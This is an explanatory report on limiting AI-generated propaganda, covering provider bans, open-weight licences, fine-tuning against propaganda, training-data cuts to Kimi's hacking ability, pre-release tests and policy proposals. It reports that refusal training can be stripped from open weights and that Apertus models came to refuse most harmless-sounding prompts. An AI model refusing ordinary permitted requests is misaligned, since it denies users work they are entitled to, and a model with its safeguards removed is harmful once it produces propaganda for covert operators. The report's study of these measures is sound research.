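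This kind of monitoring requires a company to examine private requests from its customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. It also misses whatever a campaign does elsewhere. OpenAI mostly didn't see the operators of the Russian front organisation in Latin America use ChatGPT to create the campaign's content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

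### Bans and shared leads

A banned user can open another account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that came back after an earlier ban. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but the operators used VPNs, services that disguise a user's location. They had ChatGPT write prompts for videos, apparently for use with other companies' models.

The faster a provider finds a banned campaign's next account, the more time the campaign loses. If a replacement account takes r days to set up and works for d days before the provider closes it, the campaign loses r/(r + d) of its time. With one day of setup and 30 days of use, it loses about 3%. If the provider closes the account after two days instead, the campaign loses a third. Investigators who learn an operator's habits can find new accounts sooner, which can make later bans much more effective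 than the first.

Companies can also find accounts faster by telling one another what to look for. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that operators combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different models for different tasks. One provider may therefore see the plan, another the pictures, and a social network only the finished posts. The most useful leads are details that appear in all of these places, such as a web address, a false name or a hashtag. Investigators found posts from the campaign against Takaichi through a hashtag. OpenAI publishes its findings partly so that other companies can use them, and it passed information about the Russian and Iranian front operations to the authorities.

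Sharing tips between companies helps less against a campaign that runs its own model, because no provider has the prompts. Companies may still be able to use a tip from a website or social network to connect the campaign's accounts. Sharing also spreads mistakes. If one company wrongly identifies someone as a propagandist and others act on the tip without checking, an innocent person could lose access to several services at once.

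### Licences

The developer of an open-weight model can attach conditions to its use. Apertus 1.5, a pair of models with 8 and 70 billion parameters developed by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS, has a permissive licence, Apache 2.0. According to *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), people must also agree to an acceptable-use policy before they download the weights. The download page records their agreement and gives the team a way to send them updates.

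This arrangement is useful for a hospital or a software company that wants to hear about problems. It does little against a covert operator, who can tick a box under a false name or get a copy from someone else. To enforce a licence, the developer has to find out that somebody broke it, identify the person and sue them in a court that has power over them. The developer probably wouldn't detect a violation from a 300-word letter with no watermark.

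Licences work much better on businesses than on propaganda offices. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that new licences for Chinese open-weight models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A large company will usually comply, because it has assets to lose and its engineers, suppliers and customers may know which model it runs. A propaganda office has none of these reasons to comply, so licences mostly restrain the users least likely to run a covert campaign.

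### Training a model away from propaganda

Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (*When Agents Persuade*, 2026) tested whether training can make a model stop writing propaganda. They first asked three models to turn the main claims of 1,000 news articles into persuasive articles in the style of propaganda. A classifier they had trained on human-written examples labelled 99% of the articles by GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 as propaganda, and 77% of those by Llama 3.1. Even when they told GPT-4o beforehand not to produce such material, the classifier flagged 99% of its articles.

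The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning showed the model neutral articles to imitate. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gave it pairs of articles on the same claim, one neutral and one propagandistic, and raised the probability of the neutral one relative to the other. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combined imitation and comparison in a single round of training. They tested each version on 250 new claims:

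| Version of Llama 3.1 | Articles flagged as propaganda | Rhetorical techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

The classifier also flagged 14.4% of the articles that the original Llama wrote when asked for neutral text, so the two best methods cut the flagged share for propaganda requests to about the same level as for ordinary ones. Two people who checked 50 of the ORPO version's articles agreed that at least 49 were not propaganda.

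The test was easy in one respect because the request openly asked for propaganda, whereas a real operator can ask for a persuasive article without using that word. The classifier and the count of techniques also measure style, such as name-calling, appeals to fear and patriotic slogans. Facts and evidence persuaded better than stories or moral appeals in the *Levers* experiments, so a calm, one-sided article could pass this test and persuade at least as well as a ranting one. Jose and colleagues did not measure whether readers changed their minds.

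People can also undo refusal training once a model's weights are public. The training still restrains those who use the model without modifying it, including many who use it through a hosting company, and some careless propagandists would probably give up if the model refused.

Overcautious training burdens ordinary users but not an operator who retrains the model. Xu and colleagues tracked how often the Apertus 1.5 models refused prompts from a test made up largely of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The smaller model refused 3.6% of the prompts after it had learned to follow instructions and 81.5% at the end of training. The larger model's rate rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Some of the prompts deserve a refusal, so the final figures overstate the problem, but the trend is clear. Most of the smaller model's increase came from a round of direct preference optimization (DPO) meant to bring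 its answers closer to what people prefer.

### Leaving skills out of the training data

Removing a model's refusals doesn't give it a skill it never learned. Moonshot tried to keep Kimi K3.1 Pro from learning to hack before publishing the model's weights in November 2026. Its ability to break into software had risen steadily with more training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that nobody had set out to teach it this. The skill came from security material in the general training data and from security exercises among the model's practice tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

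Moonshot then gave the model the code of real programs with known flaws, such as the Linux kernel, and counted how often it could take control of them within three attempts. A version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version on 81.0%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model could still do most of what Moonshot had tried to remove. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3%. The rest of the training had therefore added far more hacking ability than the cuts removed. Another open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%.

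Persuasive writing would be much harder to remove than instructions for attacking software. Those instructions are at least partly separable from instructions for writing software, so a developer can search for them and delete them. Persuasion occurs throughout ordinary prose, including newspaper columns, charity appeals, court judgments and job applications, and a model developed without all of that would write badly. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, persuasive models differed from unpersuasive ones mostly in whether their messages were legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. A writing assistant needs those abilities, so a developer cannot remove them.

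Removing a model's knowledge of one subject would be more practical but would give little protection, because an operator can put the facts or lies in the prompt. Goldstein and colleagues did this when they gave GPT-3 a few sentences of real propaganda.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot does not want to publish weights that would exceed the most advanced existing hacking abilities. The company argues that open models help organisations check and repair their own software. The company's limit is based on marginal risk, and would permit nearly any release if applied to short persuasive texts.

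### Tests before release

A developer that cannot recall a model after release has a strong reason to test it first. The Apertus team tested its release candidates for several kinds of misuse in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. For misuse by hostile users, it also tested versions with the refusals removed, which is good practice for an open model because anyone can remove them. The team gave early access to a security company and two Swiss government laboratories, and its head of safety made a recommendation before the decision to release.

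For the test of influence operations, the testers assumed an attacker working in a language with relatively little training data. They gave the model detailed descriptions of invented people and examples of real text, and had it write social media biographies, posts and short articles. They reported that, in several less-used languages, they could not produce text that evaded common free online detectors.

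The result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because free detectors are unreliable. If a detector flags most human writing in a language, as one did in Kazakh, it may also flag Apertus's text, however natural it is. Interpreting the result requires knowing how often the same detectors flagged human writing in those languages, and the published account doesn't include that figure. A campaign in Serbian also succeeds if voters find its posts natural and convincing, even if a detector would flag them. Showing native speakers the texts mixed with human-written ones would have tested this directly.

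The choice of languages was sensible, though, because in other parts of the assessment the team found fewer refusals or worse answers in its low-resource test language than in the others. Language can also matter in unexpected ways. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) put ten disputed claims about Russia's war against Ukraine to four open-weight models in English, Ukrainian and Russian. All four shared a base model, but other developers had adapted three of them for Ukrainian or Russian speakers. A Ukrainian-oriented version showed the weakest resistance to Russian disinformation when questioned in Russian, and the Russian-oriented version rejected it most strongly.

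Four models are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a developer cannot assume its test results will still hold after somebody adapts the model for another audience. The developer also cannot test every version that others will make from the model it publishes.

### What open models are good for

Researchers often need open weights. Without them, Jose and colleagues could not have retrained Llama 3.1 on their own hardware, and Hackenburg and colleagues could not have given 22 models the same training. Apertus's developers also publish its training data and code, so researchers can trace the model's behaviour to the data. Its first version was trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, many of which commercial developers have little reason to serve.

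Businesses care more about cost and control. Airbnb told congressional investigators that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models help the company handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls daily. Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers. The congressional committees accepted that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk that customers' data will reach China.

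Open models also limit what the leading companies can charge. If a hosted model becomes too expensive or its provider withdraws it, a customer can move some of the work to an open model. Restrictions on open weights would therefore raise costs for many legitimate users.

### What governments have proposed

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting the open-weight models then available, but it did not rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare the risks of open models with those of closed models and existing technology, and be ready to act if the risks of open models grew. This position was reasonable for the models of 2024, but it depended on continued monitoring.

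The EU's AI Act treats open models more leniently unless they are very large. Developers who publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence do not have to supply the technical documentation that the law requires of others, though they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer then also has to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

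A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed for training at

6 × parameters × training tokens

The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 17 trillion tokens over its two versions. That took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. A model with 7 billion parameters would need about 240 trillion tokens to reach it, 14 times as many as Apertus. Qwen1.5-7B, a model of that size, was already about as persuasive in short messages as much larger models. A threshold based on computing power makes sense for dangers that appear first in the largest models, such as advanced hacking, but it does not cover less capable models that can still write letters.

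In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees raised a different concern, dependence on China. The House Homeland Security Committee compared Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and the government later had to pay to remove. The committees argue that models could be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. DoorDash estimated that replacing one such model could take six months.

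The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says American companies should not have to choose between expensive or proprietary domestic models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, evaluating them systematically, and requiring records of which models a product contains. The committees also want an American open-weight initiative.

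The chairmen's worries about dependence and security are serious, but their remedies would do little about mass-produced text. A ban that applies to federal contractors would not affect a propagandist abroad. A cheap American open model would help hospitals and small companies, but users who removed its refusals could produce propaganda with it about as easily as with a Chinese one.

China is also considering restrictions. In October 2026 it published draft export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict tools that find software flaws, AsiaOne reports. Like Moonshot's cuts, these controls target a skill that regulators can at least describe separately, whereas nobody could write a similar rule for the ability to compose a good letter.

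### Controls after the text leaves the model

A campaign needs accounts, websites or named senders whatever model it uses, and these take longer to replace than text. A social network can remove linked accounts whether a person or a machine wrote their posts. In the campaign against Takaichi, platforms took down nearly 200 accounts within days. Removing an established account does the most damage, because the operator may need years to attract another 600,000 followers, even if it can write another thousand posts in an afternoon.

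These powers also need limits. The Chinese operators who targeted dissidents claimed to have filed thousands of false reports against one man's account on X. A platform that suspends accounts based on the number of complaints can therefore silence the people propagandists are targeting. Evidence that accounts are run together is a safer basis for removal than complaints about what they post.

The companies that register web addresses and rent out servers can act against whole groups of sites. CopyCop registered 35 of its supposedly American news sites on a single day, so a registrar that investigates one of them can also check the rest. A state-funded operator can move to its own servers or to a host that ignores complaints, as CopyCop may already have done for some of its work. It would still need new addresses, and the old links in posts and search results would stop working. Web hosts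 should look for invented staff and hidden common ownership before they act, since a real small publisher may also run several sites from one server.

Agencies and legislators can make forged letters more expensive by asking each sender to confirm by email. Generating 10,000 letters costs about $40 at the illustrative price used earlier. If each letter also needed its own working mailbox, at 10 cents apiece, the mailboxes would add $1,000, or 25 times the price of the text. A campaign that used real people's addresses without permission would have a bigger problem, because the confirmation messages would alert those people.

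Some genuine senders will ignore the confirmation message too. If one in five did, an agency that discarded unconfirmed letters would lose 2,000 of every 10,000 genuine ones. It could instead read every letter for its arguments and count only the confirmed ones as a sign of public support.
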